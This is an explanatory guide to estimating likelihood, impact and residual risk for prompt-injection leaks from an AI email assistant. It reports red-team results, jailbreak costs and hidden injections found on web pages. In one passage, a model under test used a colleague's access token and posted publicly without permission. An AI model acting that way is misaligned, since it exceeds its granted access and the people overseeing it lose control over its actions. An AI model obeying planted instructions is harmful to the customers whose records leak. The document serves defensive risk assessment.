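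All these figures count a target as lost after one success, which is the right rule for entry 14, because one forwarded file is already a breach. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes a stricter rule that counts an attack only if all k attempts succeed, so the rate falls as k grows. With the first beta curve, an attack has a 4.7% chance of working once and a 0.7% chance of working twice in a row. The stricter rule suits an entry about criminals who need a reliable jailbreak.

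### The company is always the same target

A benchmark average describes a randomly chosen scenario, but everyone who attacks the company attacks the same assistant, whose success rate may differ from that average. In Anthropic's desktop test of Opus 5 with extended reasoning on, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of attempts succeeded. If the scenarios had been equally difficult, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine of them. Instead, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, where the rate was about 7.5%. Successes were less concentrated in the coding test, where 0.56% of attempts succeeded. Attackers got through in 13 of its 40 scenarios, compared with the roughly 27 expected if all had been equally difficult.

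A company's desktop use of Opus 5 could resemble the weak scenario or one of the other 13, and the 0.54% average is wrong for both. The company can find out which it resembles only by testing its own workflow. The email company should copy its real desktop tasks into the test and allow as many attempts per scenario as it expects an attacker to make.

Real attackers usually get fewer attempts than the hundreds that testers allow. Anthropic points out that every further attempt increases the risk of detection. If employees or filters noticed one malicious email in ten and then blocked the sender, an attacker would get 10 attempts on average, and fewer than 1% of attackers would reach a fiftieth. These figures are invented, and a blocked sender can return under another name, but they make an assumption of 10 attempts easier to defend than one of 200.

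### How often attackers try

The likelihood of an event depends as strongly on the number of attack campaigns as on their chance of success. Testers can measure the chance of success in an afternoon, but the number of campaigns is much harder to establish.

Public incident reports are so far of little help in estimating likelihood. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, judge that reports of incidents involving AI are too scarce for solid statistics and may not apply to newer models. Companies also have good reasons to keep leaks quiet, and some never notice them, so the number of published cases is a minimum for the true number.

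Researchers can search for attacks directly. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts and confirmed 15,300 prompt injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one affected page per 100,000 addresses. An assistant that opened 50,000 similar pages a year would come across an affected page about once every two years. A few recurring templates accounted for most of the injections, and about 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display.

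This figure can't replace the 12 campaigns in the example. It covers web pages, while the customer service assistant mainly reads email. Site owners can also plant instructions just to interfere with automated visitors, so the figure doesn't count attempted thefts, and an assistant doesn't visit pages at random. The study does show that attackers and others already use prompt injection outside the laboratory, so a company whose assistant browses the web can't justify a frequency of zero.

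The best source for entry 14 is the company's own monitoring. Security staff can search stored email for hidden instructions, group related messages into campaigns and count the campaigns. Small counts leave a lot of uncertainty, as the 95% Poisson intervals show.

| Campaigns found | Period searched | Estimate per year | 95% interval per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 months | 12 | 2.5 to 35 |
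| 12 | 12 months | 12 | 6 to 21 |

With a 2.0% chance of success, the interval from three months of email gives a likelihood between 5% and 50%. A full year of email narrows this to between 12% and 34%. If the staff find no campaigns in a year, the average could still be as high as three a year. The same reasoning sets the upper limit on the success rate after a test with no successes.

The search will also miss some attacks. If it finds 60% of campaigns, a count of 12 means about 20 took place. Staff can estimate the share it finds by planting harmless test messages and checking how many turn up in the search.

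The past frequency of attempts may also be a poor guide after a change of model. If word spreads that a company's new assistant is easy to fool, more people will try to fool it. A weaker version can raise both the number of attempts, N, and the success rate, S, so an analyst who updates only S will underestimate the increase.

### What an attack costs

Testers can also measure how much an attacker would have to spend, as FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, did for jailbreaks in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the cost of finding a "universal" jailbreak, which FAR.AI defines as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or cybersecurity. The testers broke known jailbreak methods into components, recombined them automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models under the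 same conditions.

Developing an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested cost $58, and developing one for cybersecurity alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimate that an attacker using their method would have to spend more than $14,000.

An advantage of cost over a success rate is that the analyst can compare it with attackers' resources and potential gains. An attacker with $500 could afford to break Grok 4.5 by this method but probably not Fable 5. The analyst also doesn't need to choose a maximum number of attempts, since the attacker's money limits how many they can make.

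Still, no formula turns $58 into a likelihood. The analyst would need to know how many people want to attack, how much they would spend and how many would turn to another method. FAR.AI's figures also assume a low-effort attacker who already has its toolkit. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The price also applies only to the first person to find a jailbreak. Once that person publishes it, others can use it for almost nothing until the developer blocks it.

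FAR.AI argues that attackers will move from a well-defended model to a less defended one, so safety depends on the least defended capable model that people can reach. This is persuasive for jailbreaks, because a criminal who wants instructions can get them from any model capable of providing them. It doesn't apply to entry 14, because the customer records are behind the company's own assistant, and an attacker has to defeat that assistant to get them.

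### Attacks with several steps

Many attacks need more than one thing to go wrong. The attacker in entry 14 must make the assistant follow hidden instructions and get the records out of the company. A test that counts only delivered records, as in row 14b, covers both steps. When the available tests cover the steps separately, the analyst has to combine their results.

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple way to estimate the likelihood of a harmful event. The analyst draws a tree with the event at the top, the objectives the attacker must achieve below it, and the possible routes to each objective below that. The analyst then rates the likelihood of each route as low, moderate or high, based on the attacker's skill and on how well existing controls would stop the attempt. An objective is as likely as its easiest route, because an attacker will choose that one.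 The whole attack is as likely as its hardest objective, because the attacker must achieve every objective.

The worked case closely resembles entry 14. A developer runs a booking service and uses OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to answer customer email. A malicious customer tries to make the agent reveal other customers' records. With the default settings, both objectives and the impact rate high, which gives the top risk score of 9.

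The developer then runs the agent's commands in a sandbox without network access. This closes one route for getting data out but leaves others open, including email, so the score stays at 9. It falls to 3 only when the developer also restricts who can receive email from the agent and cleans its outgoing messages. The agent remains just as easy to manipulate throughout, because its job is to read customers' email. This is a good reason to check every route out before lowering a rating because of a single control.

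The rule is easy to apply, but it can overstate the risk when an attack has several necessary steps and understate it when an objective has several independent routes. If an attack has two necessary steps, each with a 50% chance, the rule gives 50%, while the true figure is 25% if the steps are independent. If an objective has three independent routes, each with a 20% chance, the rule gives 20%, but an attacker who tries all three has a 1 − 0.8³ chance of success, or about 49%. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may underestimate risk when several moderate routes exist, and they advise analysts to review the full set of routes as well as the easiest.

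Where the company has measured rates, multiplying them is better. In the earlier test of the desktop sessions, the assistant drafted a message to the attacker in 22% of scenarios. Suppose the company adds an approval step and employees wrongly approve one in ten of these drafts (an invented figure). The attack would then succeed in about 2.2% of scenarios. This calculation assumes that the drafts the assistant writes when fooled are no more convincing to employees than the drafts in the approval test. The company should check that assumption.

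### Rare and catastrophic misuse

Some organisations, especially AI developers, also need entries for events that have never happened, such as an attack on critical infrastructure by a group that had help from an AI model. There are no logged counts of such events from which to estimate their likelihood. Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI set out a six-step method for estimating it.

The analyst first chooses a scenario, which specifies an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The SaferAI team's classifications allow 560 combinations, so the team keeps a small set that seem realistic based on past cases and the views of cybersecurity experts. Next, the analyst breaks the scenario's risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack.

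The third step is to estimate these factors assuming attackers make little or no use of AI. This baseline comes from past cases, published statistics and expert review. To check that one expert was examining the numbers, the team secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent for review. The expert objected to all three.

The analyst then selects indicators of what an AI model can do. The team mainly uses benchmarks because they are cheap to run on each new model, while attack tests and experiments with human participants cost more and become outdated quickly. In the fifth step, experts estimate how each factor would change if a model could reliably complete a given benchmark task but nothing harder. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Each expert first works alone, giving a lowest, highest and best estimate and a level of confidence. The group then discusses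 the answers, and each expert can revise their own.

In the last step, a simulation picks an expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and calculates the result. Repeating this many times gives a range of values for the yearly chance of at least one successful attack and for the expected damage.

A single pass through the calculation might look like this. The scenario is a prolonged power cut, and all the figures are invented.

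| Factor | Baseline | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that try | 20 | 30 |
| Attempts per group per year | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Chance of entering the network | 2% | 4% |
| Chance of then reaching the control equipment | 5% | 8% |
| Chance of then causing a long power cut | 10% | 10% |
| Expected events per year | 0.001 | 0.0058 |
| Likelihood per year | 0.1% | 0.6% |

No single factor more than doubles, but together they raise the likelihood almost sixfold. As with the email assistant, the calculation multiplies the number of campaigns by the chance that each succeeds. A jailbreak success rate helps determine how many groups get the AI's help at all, and therefore where the true figure lies between the two columns, but it can't be used to estimate the other figures in the table.

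The method has serious limits. The experts' ranges reflect uncertainty about the average outcome, so the simulation probably understates risks in which rare cases cause most of the damage. The method also treats the number of attackers as unrelated to their chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people. Finally, one scenario can take scarce experts up to a month of part-time work.

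*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine experts made estimates for one of them, and AI models playing the part of experts helped cover the others. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of the time than without AI. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about the chance of success. Frequency is therefore the weak part of these estimates, as it is for entry 14.

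### Likelihood levels and the charge of false precision

The company's five-point scale is no use for such events because its lowest score covers everything below 5%, so a risk of one in thirty gets the same score as a risk of one in a million. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) offers a scale that separates them. Probabilistic risk assessment is a method from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace, in which engineers trace the chains of events that could lead to an accident and estimate the chance of each step.

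The scale has nine likelihood levels. The highest, LL-8, covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the levels below it fall by orders of magnitude to LL-0, which covers odds longer than one in a trillion. Each level applies to a stated period. For a complicated scenario, assessors estimate the probability of each step separately, for example the chance that a model has a dangerous capability, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that misuse leads to harm. They record their evidence and assumptions in a log. If team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, they use the highest well-argued estimate.

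The LL scale is too coarse for common events. Likelihoods of 15% and 45% would both be LL-8, although they score 2 and 3 on the company's scale and might justify different budgets. An organisation whose register includes both common and rare events could keep its five-point scale and divide the lowest score into tenfold bands.

An obvious objection to this arithmetic is that it makes guesses look like measurements. If the number of campaigns is a guess, so is a likelihood of 21%, and the second digit implies more precision than anyone has. Multiplying uncertain factors can also compound their errors. If five factors are each off by a factor of two in the same direction, their product is off by a factor of 32. A manager may trust "21%" more than "moderate", even when the evidence supports only the vaguer term. Murray, Quarks and colleagues, who do these calculations, advise against using their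 exact numbers for decisions at present.

They publish the numbers anyway, because experts can then see where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "moderate" may have likelihoods of 5% and 40% in mind without realizing it. If they write down their factors, they may discover that they agree about the success rate and differ only about the number of campaigns, which the company can investigate. Numerical forecasts are also easier to prove wrong. A forecast that damage will rise tenfold is clearly wrong if damage stays level, while a forecast of a "significant" rise can be defended after almost any outcome.

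Wisakanto and colleagues instead use broad likelihood bands, deliberately giving up precision. Assessors need to decide only on the order of magnitude, which is often all the evidence can support.

Both replies are sound, but neither helps if someone copies only the middle figure into the register. A score from 1 to 5 doesn't solve the problem either, because it rests on the same guesses and hides them. It is better to keep the range beside the estimate and check whether the decision would be the same at both ends. The uncertainty matters only if the decision would differ, and in that case the owner knows what to measure next.

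### What the likelihood field should hold

The likelihood field needs a period, a range and the assumptions behind them. Suppose the security team retests 50 of the desktop scenarios, with 10 attempts at each, and at least one attempt succeeds in 21 of them, or 42%. The team expects half the attackers to stop after one email, which has an 18% chance of success, and the other half to make 10 attempts. The average chance that a campaign succeeds is therefore 30%. With two campaigns a year, the expected number of events is 0.6, and the likelihood of at least one event in the year is 45%.

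For the low end of the range, the team assumes one campaign a year with a single attempt, which gives 16%. For the high end, it assumes three campaigns of 10 attempts each, which gives 72%. The invented entry for row 14b might then read as follows.

| Part of the field | Row 14b |
|---|---|
| Event | At least one customer record reaches an outsider through a desktop session |
| Period | 12 months from April 1 |
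| Best estimate and score | 45%, score 3 |
| Range | 16% to 72%, scores 2 to 4 |
| Campaigns per year | 2 (range 1 to 3), from 12 months of stored email |
| Attempts per campaign | Half of attackers make 1, half make 10 |
| Chance that a campaign succeeds | 30% (range 18% to 42%), from the company's own static tests |
| Main assumptions | Campaigns are independent; attackers don't adapt their emails; the model version and permissions stay as recorded |
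| What would raise the estimate most | Adaptive attackers, or more email going through the desktop sessions |

The score is now 3, up from 2 when the company counted one attempt and at most one attack. The whole range scores above 1, so the plan to require approval before the assistant sends anything makes sense even at the low end. The range combines two test results with the team's judgment about how attackers behave, so it isn't a 95% interval, and an adaptive test could show that the true figure is above 72%.

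The two uncertain inputs affect the likelihood about equally. The likelihood ranges from 26% to 59% if the team varies only the number of campaigns, and from 30% to 57% if it varies only the chance of success. An adaptive test would take the team a few days, while a better count of campaigns needs months of email, so the test should come first.

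## Impact, residual risk and the overall rating

Row 14b now has a likelihood of 45%, but nobody has worked out how many customer records a leak would expose or what losing them would cost. Impact is the harm a leak does if it happens. It doesn't depend on how likely the leak is, so a rare leak can have the same impact as a frequent one.

Entry 14 has kept its original impact rating of 4 through every change of model. That seems reasonable for the value of each stolen record, which is the same to a thief whichever model leaked it, but the number of records that leak at once depends on the assistant's permissions and sometimes on the model.

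### How far the damage can spread

Suppose the company has 40,000 customers (an invented figure). The assistant can read every record and write to any address, so one successful attack email could expose all 40,000. If the assistant could open only the record of the customer who wrote in, the same email would expose one. Anthropic considers prompt injection especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act for the user, so removing either ability limits the harm even if the attack success rate stays the same.

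An assistant may be able to reach more than its official permissions allow. While testing Claude Opus 4.6 internally, Anthropic staff asked it to submit code to a website where it had no login. The model searched the company's systems, found an access token that it recognized as someone else's, and used it. In another case, it found a token for the company's chat service and posted in a public channel. No attacker was involved, but one could exploit the same behavior through hidden instructions. The analyst should therefore list any passwords and tokens within the assistant's reach, as well as its official permissions.

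A more capable model can also do more harm when someone misuses it. Anthropic tested this with two simulated influence operations, one to discourage people from voting and one to inflame political divisions. It used versions of its models with reduced safety training, ran each operation nine times and scored each run against 70 criteria.

| Model | Voter suppression, criteria met | Polarisation, criteria met |
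|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 57.1% | 46.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 73.3% | 55.1% |

Opus 4.8 did better than its predecessors mainly because it recovered from setbacks such as account suspensions. Its propaganda was no better. The versions with full safety training refused almost immediately, so these results suggest that a jailbreak would be more useful to an attacker, not that one is more likely to succeed. Meeting the test criteria doesn't show that the model could sway an election, and Anthropic judges that it would still need a lot of human direction. Even so, a developer that carried over the impact rating from Opus 4.7 would have ignored a clear increase in capability.

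### When many products fail together

Products that share a model version can fail together, like the ten teams' assistants. Suppose a company has ten products, each with a 3% chance per year of an incident costing $1 million. If the products tend to fail together rather than independently, the average annual loss can stay the same while the worst year becomes much worse.

| | Incidents independent | One cause hits all ten |
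|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Chance of any loss | 26% | 3% |
| Chance of losing $5 million or more | About 1 in 185,000 | 3% |

Ten separate register rows would look the same in both columns. The company therefore needs to record which model versions, filters and suppliers its products share, and to estimate the impact of losing them together. Using several models would only partly reduce the problem, because attacks that beat a robust model often work on others.

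### Typical case, worst case and full range

Impact is rarely a single number. Suppose the company expects the following outcomes from a leak through the desktop sessions (all invented).

| Outcome | Share of leaks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A few dozen records | 80% | $50,000 |
| Several thousand records | 15% | $1 million |
| All 40,000 records | 5% | $8 million |

A typical leak costs $50,000. The average cost is $590,000, although no single leak costs that amount. A manager who planned only for the typical case would be unprepared for one leak in five.

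The UK government plans for a reasonable worst case, which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. Under government guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), departments should base each scenario on evidence such as intelligence reports, data and historical precedent. They must set a worst case for every risk so that nobody compares the best case of one risk with the worst case of another.

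This approach relies on someone's judgment of what is plausible, which can be wrong. The 2017 register put the toll of an emerging infectious disease at up to 100 deaths, three years before the COVID-19 pandemic. It treated pandemic influenza as a separate and much larger risk, so planners prepared for the wrong disease. A company that bases its worst case on past AI incidents could make a similar mistake, because those incidents involved less capable models with fewer permissions.

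The likelihood must also refer to the same event as the impact. In the UK Government's *Risk assessments*, likelihood means the chance that the worst-case scenario happens at least once in the period. For row 14b, the company expects 0.6 leaks a year and 5% of leaks expose everything, so the likelihood of the worst case is about 3%. The 45% is the chance of a leak of any size.

On the company's invented impact scale, a loss of $10,000 to $100,000 scores 2, one up to $1 million scores 3, one up to $10 million scores 4 and anything higher scores 5. The same risk can then receive four different ratings.

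| Likelihood | Impact | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Any leak, 45% (3) | Typical, $50,000 (2) | 6 |
| Any leak, 45% (3) | Average, $590,000 (3) | 9 |
| Any leak, 45% (3) | Worst case, $8 million (4) | 12 |
| Worst-case leak, 3% (1) | Worst case, $8 million (4) | 4 |

The rating of 12 is a mistake because it treats every leak as a total loss. The other three ratings are defensible, so the entry has to state which one it uses.

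### Inherent and residual risk

Inherent risk is usually defined as the risk before any controls. This is hard to determine for an AI system because a model's training to resist hidden instructions is part of its weights, and no company can switch it off. A more practical definition is the risk with the same model version, permissions and attackers, but with a named list of removable controls switched off. Residual risk is what remains with those controls on.

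The difference between the two shows what the controls achieve, provided nothing else changes. Anthropic made this comparison for Opus 4.8 in May 2026, testing it with its extra safeguards off and then on. The results below are from tests with extended reasoning on. The last two columns show the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, out of 10 attempts per scenario in the browser and 200 on the other surfaces.

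| Surface | Attempts that succeeded, off | On | Reduction | Scenarios with a success, off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 31.5% | 0.5% | 98% | 62.8% | 3.9% |
| Coding | 7.03% | 2.09% | 70% | 57.5% | 37.5% |
| Desktop | 7.14% | 5.11% | 28% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

The residual risk isn't negligible, despite the impressive browser result. If 12 attackers a year each made 10 attempts against a browser assistant like the ones in the test, the company could expect about 0.47 successful attacks a year and a 37% chance of at least one. Without the safeguards, at least one success would be practically certain.

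On the desktop, Anthropic found no statistically significant change in a persistent attacker's success rate when safeguards were added. The measured rate was higher with the safeguards, but the test had only 14 scenarios, and in one of them the attacker went from no successes in 200 attempts to one.

The same caution applies to Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's desktop test, attacks succeeded within 200 attempts in 11 of 14 scenarios (78.6%) without safeguards and 8 (57.1%) with them. If the safeguards did nothing and three scenarios changed by chance, all three would improve one time in eight. The success rate for single attempts fell from 17.8% to 9.7%, which is better evidence that the safeguards work because it is based on far more attempts. Anthropic expects lower rates in real use because the test gave a strong attacker a simplified setting.

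Comparing attack success rates across different model versions or attackers can badly mislead an analyst. In February, attacks on Opus 4.6 without safeguards succeeded in 2.06% of browser scenarios. In May, attacks on Opus 4.8 with safeguards succeeded in 3.9%. The May test used much stronger attacks, so the higher rate does not show that safeguards increase the risk.

The effect of a control doesn't carry over between versions either. In the May browser test, safeguards prevented 98% of attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 4.8, 90% against Opus 4.7 and only 53% against Sonnet 4.6. A company using Sonnet 4.6 that borrowed the Opus 4.8 figure would expect a residual rate of 0.8%, but the measured rate was 23.6%. The safeguards include detectors trained on each model's internal activity, which may be one reason for the difference.

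Controls also change between versions. In an earlier browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% with no safeguards, 7.6% with its old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. An update can also weaken a control on purpose. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced safeguards that raised 15 times fewer false alarms in live traffic, but attacks on Opus 4.6 then succeeded in three of 389 browser scenarios, up from one. This increase could be chance, but the rate also rose for the two other models tested.

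A control reduces residual risk only where it runs. VentureBeat points out that the 0.5% browser result applies to Anthropic's own products, such as its Chrome extension. Companies that build their own assistant directly on the model don't get the safeguards in those products, so 31.5% is the better starting point for them. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* questions whether the safeguards close the model's robustness gap, since they are a patch added at deployment. That is a fair criticism of a claim about the model, but it matters less for a register, because residual risk describes the whole deployment and the patch counts if someone has checked that it is on.

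### Why two controls don't simply multiply

Suppose an email filter misses 20% of attacks and an employee who approves outgoing messages misses 10%. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that 2% of attacks will get past both. This is correct only if the attacks that fool the filter are no more likely than others to fool the employee.

Usually they are more likely to, because some attackers are better than others. Suppose 80% of the emails are crude and 20% are skilful.

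| | Crude emails | Skilful emails | All emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Missed by the filter | 5% | 80% | 20% |
| Missed by the employee | 2.5% | 40% | 10% |
| Missed by both | 0.125% | 32% | 6.5% |

The true combined failure rate is more than three times the product of the filter's and the employee's overall failure rates, because the filter removes most of the easy attacks and the employee mainly sees the hard ones. The correct calculation multiplies the filter's failure rate by the employee's failure rate on the attacks that got past the filter, which here is 20% × 32.5% = 6.5%.

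Anthropic's coding test of May 2026 provides real data to check this, because it switched reasoning and safeguards on and off separately. Both reduced the success rate. The prediction below multiplies the success rate with neither by the proportion that remains with reasoning alone, and then by the proportion that remains with safeguards alone.

| Model | Neither | Reasoning only | Safeguards only | Both, predicted | Both, measured |
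|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 17.44% | 7.03% | 4.11% | 1.66% | 2.09% |
| Opus 4.7 | 10.43% | 2.34% | 1.76% | 0.39% | 0.43% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 45.26% | 12.71% | 8.70% | 2.44% | 2.99% |

Multiplying slightly underestimated the rate, which was measured at 9% to 26% higher than predicted. The error was much larger for Sonnet 4.6 in the browser, where the predicted rate was 13.4% and the measured rate was 23.6%.

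Controls can also fail for the same reason. If the company used the same model to read emails and to check outgoing messages, one hidden instruction might work on both. The safest approach is to test controls together, as Meta did with two of its guards against prompt injection. According to VentureBeat, the pair reduced the attack success rate on a public benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%.

Overlap also affects which controls a company should buy. *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that choosing from the top of a priority list may not reduce risk the most when the benefits of different measures are uncertain and correlated. The same problem arises in a simpler case where, out of 100 attacks, control A stops 80, control B stops 70 of the same 80, and control C stops 15 of the remaining 20. A company that can afford two controls and ranks them individually would buy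 A and B, which together stop 80 attacks, even though A and C would stop 95.

### What a risk matrix gets wrong

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other. Each cell has a rating, often a colour or the product of the two scores. Entry 14 began with a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 4, which gave it a rating of 8 out of 25.

In 2008, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox published a mathematical critique of such grids. As Talbot (2018) summarises it, a matrix can give very different risks the same rating and can even rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Both problems are easy to produce on the email company's scales.

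| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Matrix rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21% | $1.1 million | 3 × 4 = 12 | $231,000 |
| B | 49% | $9.5 million | 3 × 4 = 12 | $4,655,000 |
| C | 19% | $9 million | 2 × 4 = 8 | $1,710,000 |
| D | 21% | $110,000 | 3 × 3 = 9 | $23,100 |

Risks A and B share a cell, although B's expected loss is 20 times A's. Risk D ranks above risk C, although C's expected loss is 74 times D's.

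Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than a random ranking. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain the example, which uses a grid with only two levels on each side. Low likelihood with low impact counts as low risk, and one high with one low counts as medium. Now suppose the more severe risks are always the less frequent ones, so that

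frequency = 0.75 − severity,

with both scales running from 0 to 1 and divided at 0.5. A risk with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35. The matrix rates it low, and its true size is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. A risk with a severity of 0.7 has a frequency of 0.05. The matrix rates it medium, but its true size is only 0.035. In fact, every medium risk on this line is smaller than every low one. A coin toss would get half of these comparisons right, and the matrix gets them all wrong.

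The example is artificial, but severe events do tend to be rare in practice because organisations work hardest to prevent their worst accidents. The blog Eight to Late (2009) makes the same point about negative correlation when it explains Cox's proof.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested the criticism on Canadian data about 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). The low category covered a thousandfold range of risk, from 0.003 to 3, which supports Cox's complaint about poor resolution. However, every medium risk in the real data was larger than every low one. They found a reversal only after adding artificial cases from a curve fitted to the data. They conclude that the problem is real but was limited in practice, and that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

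Talbot defends matrices on similar grounds, saying that they produce timely results in a workshop and present a lot of information in one picture. These are good reasons to draw a matrix. If two managers put entry 14 in different cells, they will see that they disagree and can ask each other why. But these benefits do little to justify allocating the budget by the product of two scores.

### Multiplying scores in a hospital

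In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) apply the usual method to an AI system that answers medical queries and has access to patient records. They consider attackers who want to interfere with treatment, steal records or make the system unavailable. Like Van hamme and colleagues, they draw a tree of attack paths for each goal and take the likelihood from the most plausible path. They then score likelihood and harm from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores.

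The trees are the best part of the method because they record what must be true before each attack can work, which shows when several risks have a common cause. For example, hidden instructions and poisoned medical references both depend on the system accepting outside material without cleaning it.

The scores are harder to interpret. A likelihood of 4 means that known techniques exist and the defences are moderate. It describes how difficult the attack is, but doesn't specify a time period or account for how many people might try it. On the impact scale, 1 means no clinical harm and 5 means life-threatening harm or failure of the whole system. This scale suits attacks on treatment better than the theft of records, which can do serious damage without affecting anyone's health. The UK register assesses impact in seven areas, including human welfare, the economy and security, and the most severe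 consequences determine the score.

Multiplication also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. An almost certain attack that causes minor harm scores 5 × 2 = 10, and an unlikely attack that could kill someone scores 2 × 5 = 10. On many scales, however, each step multiplies the likelihood or impact. If each step on both scales meant a tenfold increase, a risk scored 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact would be as large as one scored 3 for both, but their products would be 5 and 9. Multiplying such scores systematically understates rare, severe risks. Adding them would rank the risks correctly, at least when the risks sit at the same point within their bands.

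### Loss exceedance curves

A loss exceedance curve shows, for each amount of money, the chance that losses in a year will reach it. An analyst can draw one for row 14b from the expected number of leaks and the range of costs:

chance of a leak costing at least x = 1 − exp(−leaks per year × share of leaks costing at least x).

This ignores the small chance that several cheap leaks add up to an expensive year. The table gives points on the curve for the present setup and for two possible changes. The assumptions are that an approval step would stop nine leaks in ten, whatever their size, and that limiting the assistant to one customer's record would keep the cost of each leak at $50,000, mostly for investigation, without changing the number of leaks.

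| | Present setup | Approval step | One-record limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing $50,000 or more | 45% | 5.8% | 45% |
| Chance of losing $1 million or more | 11% | 1.2% | Almost 0% |
| Chance of losing $8 million or more | 3.0% | 0.3% | Almost 0% |
| Expected loss per year | $354,000 | $35,400 | $30,000 |

The two changes reduce the expected loss by about the same amount but leave very different risks. The approval step makes leaks rare, though one could still expose everything, while the one-record limit keeps every leak small without making leaks less common. A single score can't show this difference. The curve also shows that the worst case accounts for $240,000 of the $354,000 expected loss, even though it has the lowest rating of the four calculated earlier.

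The FAIR Institute, an association of cyber risk professionals, recommends this kind of analysis in *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber and Enterprise Risk* (2025), a letter to NIST. The letter argues for stating impact in money where possible, because companies already assess market and credit risks that way. It also recommends including controls in the estimate from the start, since weak controls make an attack more likely to succeed. The institute promotes its own method for doing this, so it isn't a neutral source, but the argument holds for entry 14.

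A curve's accuracy depends on its inputs. If 1% of leaks exposed all the records instead of 5%, the chance of losing $8 million would fall from 3.0% to 0.6%, and the expected loss by more than half, to about $163,000. The company has never had such a leak, so both percentages are guesses. Money is also a poor measure of deaths or lost rights, which need separate scales.

### A separate limit for catastrophes

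Even a perfect estimate of the expected loss can mislead. A 40% chance of losing $1.25 million and a 0.1% chance of losing $500 million both have an expected loss of $500,000 a year. A company worth $50 million could survive the first loss several times. The second would put it out of business, so it would have no later good years to bring its average loss down. Yet the company's matrix scores the first risk 12 and the second 5.

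The problem is worse when the harm falls on other people. The invented scenario of an AI-assisted attack causing a long power cut had a likelihood of 0.6% per year. With a likelihood score of 1 and the maximum impact score of 5, it would score 1 × 5 = 5, below the email assistant's original rating of 8. The UK guide describes a national power outage as a low-likelihood risk but still lists it among the country's most significant, because the impact would be catastrophic.

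In NIST's *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management*, Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025) note that the highest-priority risks may not be those with the greatest exposure. They expect senior leaders to set the organisation's risk appetite, as a numerical range where possible. For catastrophes, the clearest way to state this appetite is as a limit that specifies a level of harm and the highest acceptable chance of reaching it. Any risk above the limit goes to senior leaders, however low its score.

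The limit on the chance of a ruinous loss has to apply to all scenarios combined. If the limit is 0.1% a year, five separate scenarios at 0.08% each would all pass, although together they come to about 0.4%. Scenarios that share a cause need a joint estimate.

Any such limit is partly arbitrary, and estimates of rare events are too rough to separate 0.09% from 0.11%. The company can allow for this by treating a risk as over the limit whenever the upper end of its estimated range is. The board will then sometimes spend an hour on a harmless risk.

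### The fields for row 14b

Suppose the company's board will accept at most a 1% chance per year of losing over $5 million through its AI assistants. To measure inherent risk, the security team switches off both email filters in a test copy of the system and repeats the desktop tests with the same model version and attacks. The chance that a campaign succeeds rises from 30% to 55%. Assuming two campaigns a year, this gives the following invented entry.

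| Field | Row 14b |
|---|---|
| Typical impact | A few dozen records, $50,000, score 2 |
| Reasonable worst case | All 40,000 records, $8 million, score 4 |
| What limits the spread | Nothing at present; the assistant can read every record and write to any address |
| Shared with other rows | Model version and both email filters, with 14a |
| Inherent risk | 67% chance of a leak per year with both filters off |
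| Residual risk | 45% per year with both filters on (range 16% to 72%) |
| Expected loss | $354,000 per year (range $106,000 to $743,000) |
| Chance of losing over $5 million | 3.0% per year (range 0.9% to 6.1%) |
| Board's limit | 1% per year; exceeded |
| Matrix rating, for display | Typical case 3 × 2 = 6; worst case 1 × 4 = 4 |
| Planned response | One-record limit, then approval before sending |

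The loss ranges reflect only the uncertainty about how many leaks will happen. They would be wider if they also reflected the uncertainty in the guesses about what each leak costs.

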